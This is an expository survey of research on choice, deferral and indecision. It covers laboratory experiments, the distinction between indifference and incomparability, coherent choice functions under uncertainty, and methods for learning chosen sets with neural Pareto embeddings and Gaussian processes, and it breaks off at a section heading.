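*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou et al., 2022) reports two experiments testing whether people choose more consistently when they are free to defer. The experiments took place at the University of St Andrews in 2013–14 and 2018 and used five headsets that cost about the same but had different features. Every participant saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. Some had to pick one headset from each menu, while the others could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

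At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each participant, who then had to make a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred or changed their minds paid for it out of an initial sum of £7 or £8. Deferring cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while switching to a different headset cost £4 or £6. Participants learned nothing new before the final choice in the second experiment, but in the first they could try out the headsets, so deferring might have been a way of buying information.

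About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on nearly half of the menus. The main result, pooled across both experiments, is that 57% of the 128 people forced to choose never contradicted themselves in the headsets they picked, compared with 71% of the 154 who could defer (p = 0.018). The gap was 14 percentage points in each experiment, but it was not significant at the 5% level in either one alone.

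Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by simulating random choices from the same menus. Random choices almost never pass the consistency test when they cover all 26 menus, but they pass about 10% of the time on the menus from which the free group chose. Subtracting these rates from the observed pass rates leaves 57% for the forced group and 61% for the free group. This four-point difference is smaller than its standard error for groups of this size, so it is weak evidence that freedom to defer makes the remaining choices more consistent.

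The results for indecisive people are more persuasive. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions. Among the most indecisive third, 47% were fully consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to defer (p = 0.003). The figures for the most decisive third were 70% and 72%. The mechanical effect is probably larger for indecisive people, because those who deferred were more indecisive on average, but forced choice does seem to reduce consistency mainly among indecisive people, as one would expect.

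Gerasimou's model of indecision fitted 81% of the people who deferred better than ordinary utility maximisation did, but this is an easy test to pass because the ordinary model counts every deferral as an error. More impressively, the model fitted 30% of them perfectly. One participant picked v from {v, w, y} and z from {w, y, z}, but deferred when offered v and z together, with or without w and y. The model explains these choices if the participant preferred both v and z to w and y but could not compare v with z. The experimenters did not fit the other two models, but neither looks promising here, because larger menus did not noticeably increase deferral, at least up to five headsets, and participants who deferred knew they would eventually have to pick from the same headsets.

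Some of the deferrals may not reflect indecision. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, where deferring cost money and had no benefit. Even so, 58 people deferred on at least one of these menus. The analysis excludes these people, leaving 86 in the free group. The consistency results are stronger when the 58 are included. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so the experimenters could not identify similar participants.

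The same team also ran an experiment in Alicante in which people chose between pairs of lotteries. Cycles were more common than with headsets. The people who deferred were more consistent than everyone else, but the forced and free groups did not differ significantly overall.

### What forced answers hide

When people who can't decide have to answer anyway, their answers look like preferences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much information this destroys. Suppose a researcher asks many people, once each and anonymously, whether they prefer the first or the second of two options. On any occasion a person prefers the first, prefers the second or can't choose, and in the last case they flip a fair coin. Let m be a person's chance of preferring the first option minus their chance of preferring the second. Three numbers describe the population:

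- μ is the average of m. The share of people who answer "first" is (1 + μ)/2.
- τ is the variance of m between people, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the average chance that a person can't choose.

Forced answers determine μ and nothing else. The other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The upper limits hold because |m| can't exceed a person's chance of having a preference. Averaging over people gives the first limit, |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, so the average of m² is also at most 1 − α. That average equals τ + μ², which gives the second limit. Saravanan and colleagues prove that each point in the region corresponds to some population.

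When answers split 50–50, μ is 0 and the region is a triangle. At one corner, everybody's preference changes at random from one occasion to the next. At another, half the people always prefer the first option and half always prefer the second. At the third, nobody can ever choose. Even an unlimited number of forced answers would not help to distinguish these populations.

A 70–30 split looks more informative, but it leaves a large region too. Here μ = 0.4, so α can be anything up to 0.6 and τ anything up to 0.84 − α. The four corners of the region correspond to these populations:

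| Population | α | τ | Gives a different answer when asked again | Would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the first option 70% of the time and the second 30% | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0% |
| 70% of people always prefer the first, 30% always prefer the second | 0 | 0.84 | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone prefers the first 40% of the time and can't choose 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0 | 42% | 60% |
| 40% of people always prefer the first, 60% can never choose | 0.6 | 0.24 | 30% | 60% |

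In the last two populations nobody ever prefers the second option, although it receives 30% of the answers.

Asking the same people again reveals τ. Two different people give different answers 42% of the time in all four populations. If people disagree with their own earlier answers less often than that, the difference must come from lasting disagreement, and τ is exactly twice the gap. In the fourth population the gap is 12 percentage points, so τ = 0.24. But repeated questions don't reveal α. If the undecided 60% instead had real preferences that changed at random, they would produce the same repeated answers. (Picks from three options offer another way to learn about lasting differences between people.)

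An abstain button has the opposite strengths. It measures α directly, and the remaining answers give μ. But it can't show whether the same people abstain each time, which is how the last two populations differ. A researcher who uses both methods can recover all three numbers.

These results depend on how people behave. The calculation for repeated questions assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know what kind of person they are. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent will look like someone with a lasting preference.

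The assumption that undecided people answer as if flipping a fair coin matters even more. Suppose 30% of people prefer the second option, nobody prefers the first, and the other 70% can't choose and pick whichever comes first. The answers then split 70–30 in favour of the first option, which nobody prefers. If the researcher doesn't know how undecided people answer, forced answers don't even determine μ.

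A single abstain button also doesn't distinguish people who find two options equally good from people who can't compare them. Separate buttons would show the share of each, if people can tell which applies to them.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their own proofs. In these simulations, only repeated questions combined with an abstain button reliably distinguished noise, lasting disagreement and inability to choose. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real people would use the button. The method could also need a lot of data. Suppose a researcher wants 95% confidence about whether τ and α are above or below chosen thresholds for one question, and the true values are at least 0.1 from those thresholds. The paper's guarantee requires about 1,000 answers with an abstain button, 15,000 pairs of repeated answers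 and 61,000 ordinary forced answers. These are cautious upper bounds, and the simulations used only 512 forced answers per question and at most 64 of each of the other kinds.

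## What chosen and rejected options reveal

People can often choose well without being able to explain how they do it. *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* (Benavoli, Piga and Azzimonti, 2021) gives the example of trained factory staff who know what a good product must be like but have never put the requirements into words. They can still sort a batch into products they would accept and products they would reject. To learn their preferences from this sorting, we need to know what we can infer when a person rejects an option and when they accept two.

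### Rejected options

On the usual interpretation, a person who rejects x from a menu strictly prefers another option on the menu to x, but doesn't have to say which. If the menu contains only x and y, that option must be y, so the rejection amounts to the pairwise preference y ≻ x.

A larger menu gives equally definite information if the person takes only one option and has a transitive preference. Each rejected option then loses to some chosen one, as under the Pareto rule, so the only chosen option must beat all the others. Someone who takes one option out of ten therefore reveals nine pairwise preferences. The argument fails without transitivity. For example, the buyer of laptops p, q and r took only p, although p and r tied.

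If the person takes several options, the same reasoning shows only that each rejected option loses to at least one of them. The buyer who refuses to trade speed against battery life takes a, b and c from {a, b, c, d} and rejects d. Anyone who knows the scores can see that only c beats d. A seller who knows only what the buyer chose can't tell whether d loses to one of the three laptops, two of them or all three, so seven patterns fit the choice equally well. If the buyer had rejected two laptops and kept three, there would be 7 × 7 = 49.

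Even so, the seller has narrowed the 729 possible combinations of answers about the six pairs to seven. The buyer can't prefer any of a, b and c to another, or d to any of them, because then they would have rejected the worse one. In this case one more question is enough. From {a, b, d} the buyer takes all three laptops, so neither a nor b beats d, and c must beat it. A learner who can't ask another question needs a likelihood that allows for every laptop that might have beaten d.

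This interpretation of rejection makes contraction consistency automatic. If something on a small menu is better than x, it is still there when the menu grows, so the person still rejects x. Written in terms of rejected sets, the condition is

if A′ ⊆ A, then R(A′) ⊆ R(A).

The diner who rejects brownies when the alternative is apple pie, but takes brownies when there is also chocolate mousse, therefore contradicts the interpretation. Only apple pie could have beaten the brownies on the smaller menu, and apple pie is on the larger one too. Either the mousse changed the diner's preference, or the first rejection didn't express one. (People also pass over options they never noticed, which reveals no preference at all.)

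### Indifference and incomparability

If a person accepts both x and y, neither can be better than the other. Economists traditionally infer that the two are equally good, but as Benavoli and Azzimonti point out, the person may instead be unable to compare them.

Slightly improving one option can help to tell these cases apart. Take two new laptops, e = (8, 2) and f = (2, 8). Both the buyer who adds the scores and the buyer who refuses to trade one score for the other would accept either laptop. Suppose the shop also stocks a slightly better version of e, with scores of (9, 3). The buyer who adds the scores prefers it to f, by 12 points to 10. The buyer who refuses to trade prefers it to e, but would still accept either the better version or f.

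Anyone with a utility function must respond as the adding buyer does. The buyer prefers the improved laptop, e⁺, to e, so negative transitivity implies that e⁺ ≻ f or f ≻ e. The buyer accepted both e and f, so f ≻ e is false and e⁺ ≻ f must hold. A buyer who accepts both e and f, and prefers e⁺ to e but not to f, can't be maximising a utility function.

The improvement has to be small, because a person could prefer a much better option to both of the original options even if they can't compare those two with each other. For example, either buyer would prefer a laptop scoring 9 on both counts to f.

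Failing the test doesn't prove that the person has conflicting criteria, either. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, discuss people who notice a difference in utility only if it exceeds some threshold, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose the threshold is 1, and a drinker's utilities are 0 for coffee x, 0.5 for coffee y and 1.2 for an improved version of x. The drinker notices that the improved coffee is better than x but not that it is better than y, and so fails the test despite caring about only one thing.

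Economists commonly believed that choices can reveal only complete preferences, which leave no two options incomparable. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that choices can in fact distinguish between the two states. Their method generalises the small-improvement test. A person is indifferent between x and y if neither is better and the two compare in the same way with every third option. That is, for every z,

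x ≻ z if and only if y ≻ z, and z ≻ x if and only if z ≻ y.

If a person prefers neither of two options to the other, but some third option separates them, meaning it compares differently with each, the person is indecisive between the two. For the buyer who refuses to trade, d separates c from a, because the buyer prefers c to d but doesn't prefer a to d.

Whether the buyer counts as indifferent or indecisive can depend on which other options there are. Among the original four laptops, a = (10, 0) and b = (0, 10) neither beat anything nor lose to anything, so by this definition the buyer is indifferent between them. No other laptop could change this, because beating a would take a speed above 10 and losing to it would take a battery score below 0. However, Benavoli, Piga and Azzimonti use a less strict definition of dominance, in which one option beats another if it scores at least as high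 on everything and higher on something. By that definition, (10, 1) beats a but not b, so the buyer is indecisive. If two options compare the same way with every other available option, calling the buyer indifferent between them does little harm, because swapping one for the other never affects the rest of the buyer's choices.

Eliaz and Ok had to weaken the weak axiom of revealed preference to allow for indecision. Suppose a menu A contains x and y, and a person chooses y from it. The weak axiom requires the person to choose x from A as well if they have ever chosen x from a menu containing y. Eliaz and Ok's version, the weak axiom of revealed noninferiority, requires this only if, for every option the person chooses from A, they have chosen x from some menu containing that option.

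The buyer who refuses to trade takes a from the full menu and takes d from {a, d}, so the original axiom would require them to take d from the full menu too. The weaker axiom doesn't, because the buyer also takes c from the full menu and never takes d when c is available. As Ok and Tserenjigmid explain, choices satisfy the weaker axiom exactly when there is a transitive preference, complete or not, under which the person always takes the options that nothing else on the menu beats. With finitely many options, these are the Pareto-rationalisable choice functions. For such a person, the sets chosen from pairs are enough to distinguish indifference from indecision, because every comparison in Eliaz and Ok's definition involves only two options.

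### When people pick only one

All of this requires the full chosen set. If we assume preferences are complete, a single pick of x from {x, y} at least shows that x is no worse than y. Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that preferences are harder to reveal without this assumption, because an indecisive person also has to select something.

Requiring people to name only one option can lead to bad decisions. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gives the example of a community choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each of them must name one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which then wins by two votes to one although nobody prefers it. If they can name both, the trees win by three votes to two. If Basel and Cora were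 undecided instead, giving them more information before the vote might be the best response, but it would be pointless if they were truly indifferent.

Repeated choices from the same menu can reveal more than a single choice. Ok and Tserenjigmid suggest treating an option as acceptable if the person ever picks it from the menu. Suppose someone picks x half the time from {x, y} and half the time from {x, z}, but always picks y from {y, z}. If they were indifferent in the first two cases, they would also have to be indifferent between y and z, so it is more plausible that they can't compare x with the other two.

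The method ignores how often a person picks each option, as long as they pick it at all. Someone who picks x over y 99 times out of 100 counts as having no strict preference between the two, although it seems more natural to suppose that they prefer x and occasionally make a mistake. If a person picks every option from every menu at least occasionally, their picks fit complete indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore regard the method as a first check that can rule out indifference or indecision as the only source of varying picks, but can't confirm that it is.

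People may also vary their picks to experiment. Suppose a diner ranks three dishes x, y, z from best to worst and usually orders the best one available, but sometimes tries the second best. Over time the diner orders both dishes from every pair, yet never orders z when all three are available. This pattern can't come from a lack of strict preference alone, because a dish that no other dish beats in a pair would also be unbeaten on the full menu.

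Experimenters can also ask for the whole chosen set. Gerasimou did this in a laboratory with 138 people and six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20 in total. Each participant saw 50 menus of two to four pairs and could choose as many pairs as they liked from each menu. At the end, the computer drew one menu. Participants who had chosen only some of its pairs then picked one from the menu to keep, and lost money if they hadn't chosen it earlier. Those who had chosen every pair received one at random.

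Participants often accepted more than one option, taking both from 16% of menus of two and at least two from 54% of menus of three. For 100 of the 138 participants, removing at most 15 of their 50 decisions made the rest consistent with a single utility function that allowed ties. Simulated people who chose at random needed at least 25 removals. The best-fitting preferences included at least one tie for 83% of the 100 participants.

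The experiment probably overestimates how often people are indifferent. People who chose both options from a menu of two received one at random, so they had a reason to leave out the worse one. On larger menus, people who left out at least one option would make the final pick themselves, so they could include a worse option without risking receiving it.

The results suggest that people did this. By contraction consistency, anyone who accepts two options together from a menu of three must also accept both when offered only those two. The average participant accepted both options from 2.4 of the 15 menus of two. Each pair appears in four menus of three, so if participants had satisfied the condition, they would have accepted pairs from those menus at most 9.7 times on average. They did so 13.4 times, counting a menu from which they took all three options as three pairs. Gerasimou also fitted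 only complete preferences, so a participant who couldn't compare two options and accepted both would look indifferent.

### A coin of unknown bias

So far, each rejected option has lost to some particular rival, even when we couldn't tell which. But a person who is uncertain about the world may have good reason to reject an option that no single rival beats. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2010) gives an example that we can describe as three bets on a coin. The person knows only that the coin's chance of landing heads, θ, is between 0.25 and 0.75.

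- Heads pays 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, or (1, 0) for short.
- Tails pays (0, 1).
- Safe pays (0.4, 0.4).

The payoffs are in utility, so they already account for any dislike of risk. The expected payoffs are θ for heads, 1 − θ for tails and 0.4 for safe.

In each pair, either bet could be the better one. Heads is better than safe if θ is 0.75 and worse if θ is 0.25, and the reverse is true for tails. But whatever θ is, either heads or tails has an expected payoff of at least 0.5, so safe is never the best of the three.

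Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules for choosing in this situation. Gamma-maximin selects the bet whose lowest possible expected payoff is highest. Maximality rejects a bet only if one other bet has a higher expected payoff for every possible θ. Their own rule, which they call coherent choice, allows any bet that has the highest expected payoff for at least one possible θ.

| Menu | Gamma-maximin | Maximality | Coherent choice |
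|---|---|---|---|
| {heads, tails} | heads, tails | heads, tails | heads, tails |
| {heads, safe} | safe | heads, safe | heads, safe |
| {tails, safe} | safe | tails, safe | tails, safe |
| {heads, tails, safe} | safe | heads, tails, safe | heads, tails |

Maximality and coherent choice give the same result on every pair but differ on the full menu, so we can't tell from answers about pairs which of the two rules a person follows. The example has the same structure as the laptops a = (10, 0), b = (0, 10) and c = (4, 4), with the scores divided by ten. The buyer who didn't yet know whether they would use the laptop at a desk or on trains rejected c for the same reason that coherent choice rejects safe.

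The argument for rejecting safe is strong, because the person can toss a second coin, known to be fair, and bet on whichever side it shows. This gives an expected payoff of 0.5 however the first coin lands, which is more than 0.4. Any method that bets on heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 also does better than safe. A theorem that Pearce published in 1984 generalizes this result. If an option on a finite menu is not best under any probability, some random mixture of the other options does better in every state.

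Maximality also rejects safe when the mixture is on the menu, because the mixture by itself beats safe for every θ. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that a person who follows maximality will take safe if we remove the mixture but leave heads and tails, even though anyone with a fair coin can recreate the mixture. A defender of caution might reply that the guarantee of 0.5 disappears once the fair coin has landed, leaving the person with an ordinary bet on heads or tails whose expected payoff could be as low as 0.25.

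A different problem with gamma-maximin is that mixing both options with the same third one can reverse the choice between them. The rule selects safe over heads, since 0.4 is more than 0.25. Suppose the person will instead receive tails with probability one half, and otherwise whichever of the two they choose. Choosing heads now gives an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever θ is. Choosing safe gives (0.2, 0.7), whose expected payoff is only 0.325 if θ is 0.75. The rule now selects heads, even though the choice matters only when the person doesn't receive tails. The independence axiom of standard expected utility theory rules out such reversals.

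### Rejection without a definite rival

Seidenfeld and colleagues extend strict preference from options to sets, which lets them describe the rejection of safe. One set is better than another if a person choosing from both together takes nothing from the second. For sets of one option each, this is ordinary pairwise preference. Under coherent choice, {heads, tails} is better than {safe}, although neither {heads} nor {tails} is. This relation between sets is transitive because their axioms include contraction consistency and a version of Aizerman's condition.

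De Bock and De Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability*, make rejection the basic notion of their theory. They call an option desirable if a person strictly prefers it to nothing, meaning a payoff of zero in every case. A set is desirable if at least one of its members is, and the person may call a set desirable without knowing which member is. The person rejects an option x from a set A exactly when the set of differences y − x, for the options y in A, is desirable.

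With the coin, switching from safe to heads changes the payoffs by (0.6, −0.4), and switching to tails changes them by (−0.4, 0.6). If θ is the probability of heads, the expected changes are θ − 0.4 and 0.6 − θ. Each is negative for some possible θ, so the person can't call either switch desirable. But the two expected changes always add up to 0.2, so at least one is positive. The person can therefore call the set of two switches desirable and reject safe, a judgement that a list of pairwise preferences can't express.

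De Bock and De Cooman derive their axioms from three assumptions about desirability.

- A payoff of zero isn't desirable.
- Options that are clearly better than zero, such as a sure gain, are desirable.
- If two options are desirable, so is their sum, and so is any positive multiple of either.

It follows, for example, that adding members to a desirable set leaves it desirable. In terms of menus, a person who rejects x still rejects it when options are added, which is contraction consistency. Aizerman's condition and non-emptiness also follow, but expansion consistency doesn't. The coherent-choice column in the table violates it, because the person chooses safe when either of the other bets is the only alternative but rejects it when both are available.

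The main theorem shows that a choice function satisfies these axioms exactly when it comes from a set of preferences by this rule: the person rejects x from A if, under every preference in the set, something in A is better than x. The better option may differ from one preference to another. For example, heads is better than safe if θ is 0.75, and tails is better than safe if θ is 0.25. The rule generalises the one for pseudo-rationalisable choice by allowing incomplete preferences, but it requires the preferences to respect the addition of payoffs.

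The axioms allow both maximality and coherent choice in the sense of Seidenfeld and colleagues. To exclude maximality, De Bock and De Cooman add the mixing property. Under this property, a person who rejects an option still rejects it when the menu no longer includes mixtures of the other options. With a further continuity condition, all the preferences in the set come from ordinary probabilities.

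*Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) describes maximality as the most conservative of the coherent choice functions that agree with a given pairwise preference. Someone who knows only a person's answers about pairs can therefore be sure that the person rejects every option that maximality rejects, but the person may also reject others.

The theory treats two chosen options as incomparable unless the person adds that they are indifferent. The small-improvement test shows how the two states differ. If θ could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, adding 0.01 to both payoffs of the heads bet doesn't make it better than tails, because at θ = 0.25 its expected payoff is only 0.26, while that of tails is 0.75. If the person knows that the coin is fair, the extra 0.01 does make the heads bet better. Van Camp, De Cooman and colleagues show how to include judgements of indifference in *Coherent choice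 functions, desirability and indifference*. Someone who knows the coin is fair considers the difference between heads and tails, (1, −1), equivalent to receiving nothing, and so can treat the two bets as the same option.

### Two possible coins

Choices from larger menus can also reveal which probabilities a person considers possible. Suppose a person has one of two coins, one with a 25% chance of landing heads and the other with a 75% chance, but doesn't know which. They might consider only those two probabilities possible, or every value between them as well. Their answers about pairs of bets would be the same in both cases, because the difference between two expected payoffs is linear in θ, the probability of heads. If the difference is positive at both 0.25 and 0.75, it is positive everywhere in between.

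A menu of heads, tails and safe, with the payoff of safe raised to 0.5, separates the two cases. If θ is 0.5, all three bets have the same expected payoff. For any other θ, either heads or tails is better than safe. A person who follows coherent choice therefore takes safe only if they consider 0.5 possible. Seidenfeld and colleagues construct a menu of this kind for any probability. To test for θ = 0.25, for example, the safe bet pays 0.25, the heads bet pays 1 and the tails bet pays one third. They prove that any two different sets of probabilities lead to different choices from at least one such menu.

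Whether to include the values in between can matter in practice. In one example, two medical experts disagree about whether a patient has an allergy. One treatment works only if the patient has it, and the other only if the patient doesn't. A third plan is to pay a small fee of 0.01 to learn the weather, then give the first treatment if it is sunny and the second if it is cloudy. The first expert puts the chance of an allergy at 40% and the chance of sun at 20%. The second puts them at 60% and 80%. Both think the allergy and the weather are unrelated.

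| | Treat as allergic | Treat as not allergic | Follow the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Second expert | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The third plan, following the weather, is not best under either expert's probabilities, but it is best under their average. Coherent choice rejects this plan if it uses only the experts' own opinions, but accepts it if all the averages in between are included. Seidenfeld and colleagues think the plan should be rejected, since both experts agree that the weather is medically irrelevant.

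That conclusion is less obvious if the person thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. The second expert considers sunshine four times as likely as the first does, so a sunny day is evidence that the second expert is right, and therefore that the patient has the allergy. Someone who initially thought the experts were equally likely to be right would raise their estimate of an allergy from 50% to 56% on seeing the sun, and would have good reason to pay the fee.

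## Learning from full sets of chosen and rejected options

A shop that has recorded which laptops a buyer accepted and rejected from a few dozen menus can try to predict what the buyer would accept from a new menu, even one that includes newly released laptops. The shop describes each laptop by features such as weight, price and processor, and looks for a rule that connects these features to the buyer's choices. The data are pairs (A₁, C(A₁)), …, (Aₘ, C(Aₘ)), where Aᵢ is a menu and C(Aᵢ) is the set of laptops the buyer accepted from it.

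Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, explain that there is no good way to get chosen sets from a single utility function. If the rule is to take the k options with the highest utility, the chosen set always has the same size. If the rule is to take everything above a threshold, the size can vary, but whether the buyer takes a laptop does not depend on which others are available. A threshold therefore cannot reproduce the choices of the buyer who refuses to trade speed against battery life, because that buyer takes d = (3, 3) when the alternative is a = (10, 0) but rejects it when the alternative is c = (4, 4).

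Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier therefore assume that the person has several hidden utilities and follows the Pareto rule. They look for a function, called a Pareto embedding, that turns each option's features into a point with one coordinate for each utility. The chosen options should be the points that no other point on the menu beats. By Moulin's theorem, a Pareto embedding can describe only people whose choices satisfy contraction consistency, expansion consistency and Aizerman's condition.

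### Learning the utilities with a neural network

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier use a neural network for the embedding and train it by reducing two penalties. The network's output zₖ(x) is its value for utility k at option x.

- A chosen option x should be ahead of every other option y on at least one utility, by a margin of at least 1. The penalty is the smallest value of 1 + zₖ(y) − zₖ(x) over the utilities k, or zero if that is negative.
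- For a rejected option v, some other option y should be ahead by at least 1 on every utility. For each y, add up max(0, 1 + zₖ(v) − zₖ(y)) over the utilities. The penalty is the smallest of these sums.

Suppose the buyer took a, b and c and rejected d, and the network places the four laptops at their true scores. Both penalties are zero because c is exactly 1 higher than d on each score. If the network moved d to (3.5, 3.5), c would still beat d, but by too little, so the first penalty would be 0.5 and the second would be 1. The second penalty depends only on the option that comes closest to beating d, so the shop doesn't have to know which laptop that is.

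The full loss has two more terms. One keeps options with similar features close together in the new space. The other pulls all the points towards zero, since shifting every point by the same amount would otherwise leave the loss unchanged.

The method was tested on 14 problems from research on optimisation with several criteria. Formulas give each option several scores, which determine the unbeaten options on each menu. Each problem had 40,960 menus of ten options. Performance was the average of the percentage of chosen options and the percentage of rejected options that the network identified correctly, so random guessing scores 50%. The network scored over 90% on five problems and beat guessing on all 14. It did significantly worse without the term that keeps similar options together. The network always used two utilities, although some problems had five criteria. Two utilities can't reproduce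 every pattern of choices that five can, which may explain some of the weaker results.

### Gaussian processes

In 2023 Benavoli and colleagues kept the Pareto rule but replaced the network with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of options, it treats their utilities as a draw from a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the utilities of any two options x and x′. A common choice is

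k(x, x′) = exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / (2ℓᵢ²)),

where xᵢ is the value of feature i. The lengthscale ℓᵢ determines how far two options must differ on that feature before their utilities become almost unrelated.

If options have a single feature and the lengthscale is 1, the utilities of options 0 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0.88, while those of options 0 and 2.36 have a correlation of 0.06. If we learned that option 0 has a utility of exactly 1, our best estimate for option 0.5 would become 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Our best estimate for option 2.36 would become 0.06, and we would be about as uncertain as before.

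Benavoli and Azzimonti list several advantages of Gaussian processes over neural networks. Gaussian processes have few parameters to tune, so they can work with small datasets. They don't restrict the utility to a particular formula, and they show how uncertain each prediction is.

The choice model gives each of its d utilities a separate Gaussian process. A buyer reports only chosen sets, not utilities, so the model also needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed choices given the utilities.

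### From utilities to chosen sets

Say that o dominates v if o is better than v on every utility. A chosen set follows the Pareto rule if it meets two conditions:

1. At least one chosen option dominates each rejected option.
2. No chosen option dominates another chosen option.

The conditions already imply that no rejected option dominates a chosen one. If a rejected option v dominated a chosen option o, then by the first condition some chosen option would dominate v, and hence also o. This would contradict the second condition.

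Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the rule with the utilities u₁(x) = cos 2x and u₂(x) = −sin 2x, and the menu {0, 0.5, 2.36}.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| 2.36 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Option 0 dominates option 0.5. Options 0 and 2.36 are each better on one utility, so neither dominates the other. The person therefore chooses the set {0, 2.36} and rejects 0.5.

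People make mistakes, and under these strict conditions a single slip would give the data a probability of zero. The model softens the conditions using an idea from a 2005 model of pairwise preferences by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani. With one utility, the probability that a person prefers x to y is Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. If the two utilities are equal, this is 50%. If x is ahead by σ it is 84%, and if x is ahead by 2σ it is 98%. A larger σ therefore means more mistakes. With several utilities, the model multiplies these probabilities:

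D(o, v) = Φ((u₁(o) − u₁(v))/σ) × … × Φ((u_d(o) − u_d(v))/σ).

We can think of D(o, v) as the probability that o appears to dominate v. The likelihood of a chosen set is then the product of two kinds of factor:

- for each pair of chosen options o and o′, the factor 1 − D(o, o′) − D(o′, o);
- for each rejected option v, the factor 1 − ∏ (1 − D(o, v)), with the product taken over all chosen options o.

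The first is the probability that neither of the two chosen options appears to dominate the other. In the second, the product is the probability that no chosen option appears to dominate v, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one does. The model multiplies the results for all the menus to get the likelihood of the dataset, assuming that mistakes on different menus are independent.

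For the menu {0, 0.5, 2.36} with σ = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The probability that neither 0 nor 2.36 appears to dominate the other is 0.73.
2. Option 0 appears to dominate 0.5 with probability 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.54.
3. Option 2.36 appears to dominate 0.5 with probability 0.30 × 0.97 = 0.29. It doesn't really dominate 0.5, but a person this prone to error might think so.
4. The factor for the rejected option is 1 − (1 − 0.54)(1 − 0.29) = 0.67.
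5. The likelihood of choosing {0, 2.36} is 0.73 × 0.67 = 0.49.

If σ is 0.1, the likelihood rises above 0.9999. A wrong choice becomes less likely as σ falls. Suppose three options have utilities (0.2, 0), (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.5, −0.5). The person should take the first two, but the likelihood of taking only the first is 0.12 when σ = 1 and approaches zero as σ does.

The formula isn't quite a probability distribution over chosen sets. For the menu {0, 0.5, 2.36} with σ = 1, the likelihoods of the seven possible chosen sets add up to 0.996. Because the formula treats the comparisons within a menu as independent, the three options can appear to dominate one another in a cycle. This has a 0.4% chance of happening, and when it does, no chosen set meets both conditions.

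The shortfall can be larger with only one utility, when the person should pick a single best option. If three options are equally good, the formula gives each a likelihood of ½ × ½ = ¼, for a total of ¾. An alternative is to add random noise to each option's utility and assume that the person picks the option with the highest result, which gives each option a likelihood of one third. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, with one utility, their formula never gives a higher value than this alternative. They interpret errors in their formula as trouble telling similar options apart, and errors in the alternative as fluctuations in the utilities. An earlier version of their choice model used fluctuating utilities, but it required an integral for each rejected option.

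### Fitting the model

The posterior, which is the distribution of the utilities given the data, is proportional to the Gaussian-process prior times the likelihood. With several utilities, it has no convenient exact form. Laplace's approximation, a common method that fits a normal distribution around the posterior's highest peak, doesn't work here because the posterior has several equivalent peaks. These arise from "label switching", meaning that exchanging the first and second utilities leaves the likelihood unchanged.

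Benavoli and colleagues use variational inference instead. They search among normal distributions q for the one that maximises

E_q[log p(data | u)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is higher when utilities drawn from q make the observed choices likely. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from the prior. In *Gaussian Processes for choice data*, Azzimonti, Benavoli and Piga (2023) estimate the first term by averaging over random draws of the utilities. The search for q also sets the lengthscales and σ.

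To predict a choice from a new menu, the computer draws utilities for the menu's options from the fitted distribution, computes the likelihood that a given subset is chosen, and averages this likelihood over many draws.

The fitted utilities need not look like the true ones, because stretching a utility, or applying any other increasing transformation, doesn't change which options dominate which. We can therefore learn about dominance from the data, but not about the scale of the utilities.

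Benavoli and colleagues have reached opposite conclusions about whether larger menus help. In both studies, they drew 200 options at random between −4.5 and 4.5, computed choices from the cosine and sine utilities above, and fitted the model to 50 or 150 menus of three or five options. In 2021, they found that the utilities were harder to estimate from menus of five than from menus of three. They reasoned that a rejected option could have lost to any one or more of the chosen options, which leaves three possibilities if a person chooses two options out of three but 15 if they choose four out of five.

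In 2023, however, Benavoli and colleagues reported that menus of five gave better estimates than the same number of menus of three, which is plausible too, because a larger menu produces more judgements. The two papers used different likelihoods and approximations, which might account for the disagreement. Neither result is strong evidence, because both come from plots of the fitted utilities rather than from measurements of predictive accuracy.

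### Choosing the number of utilities

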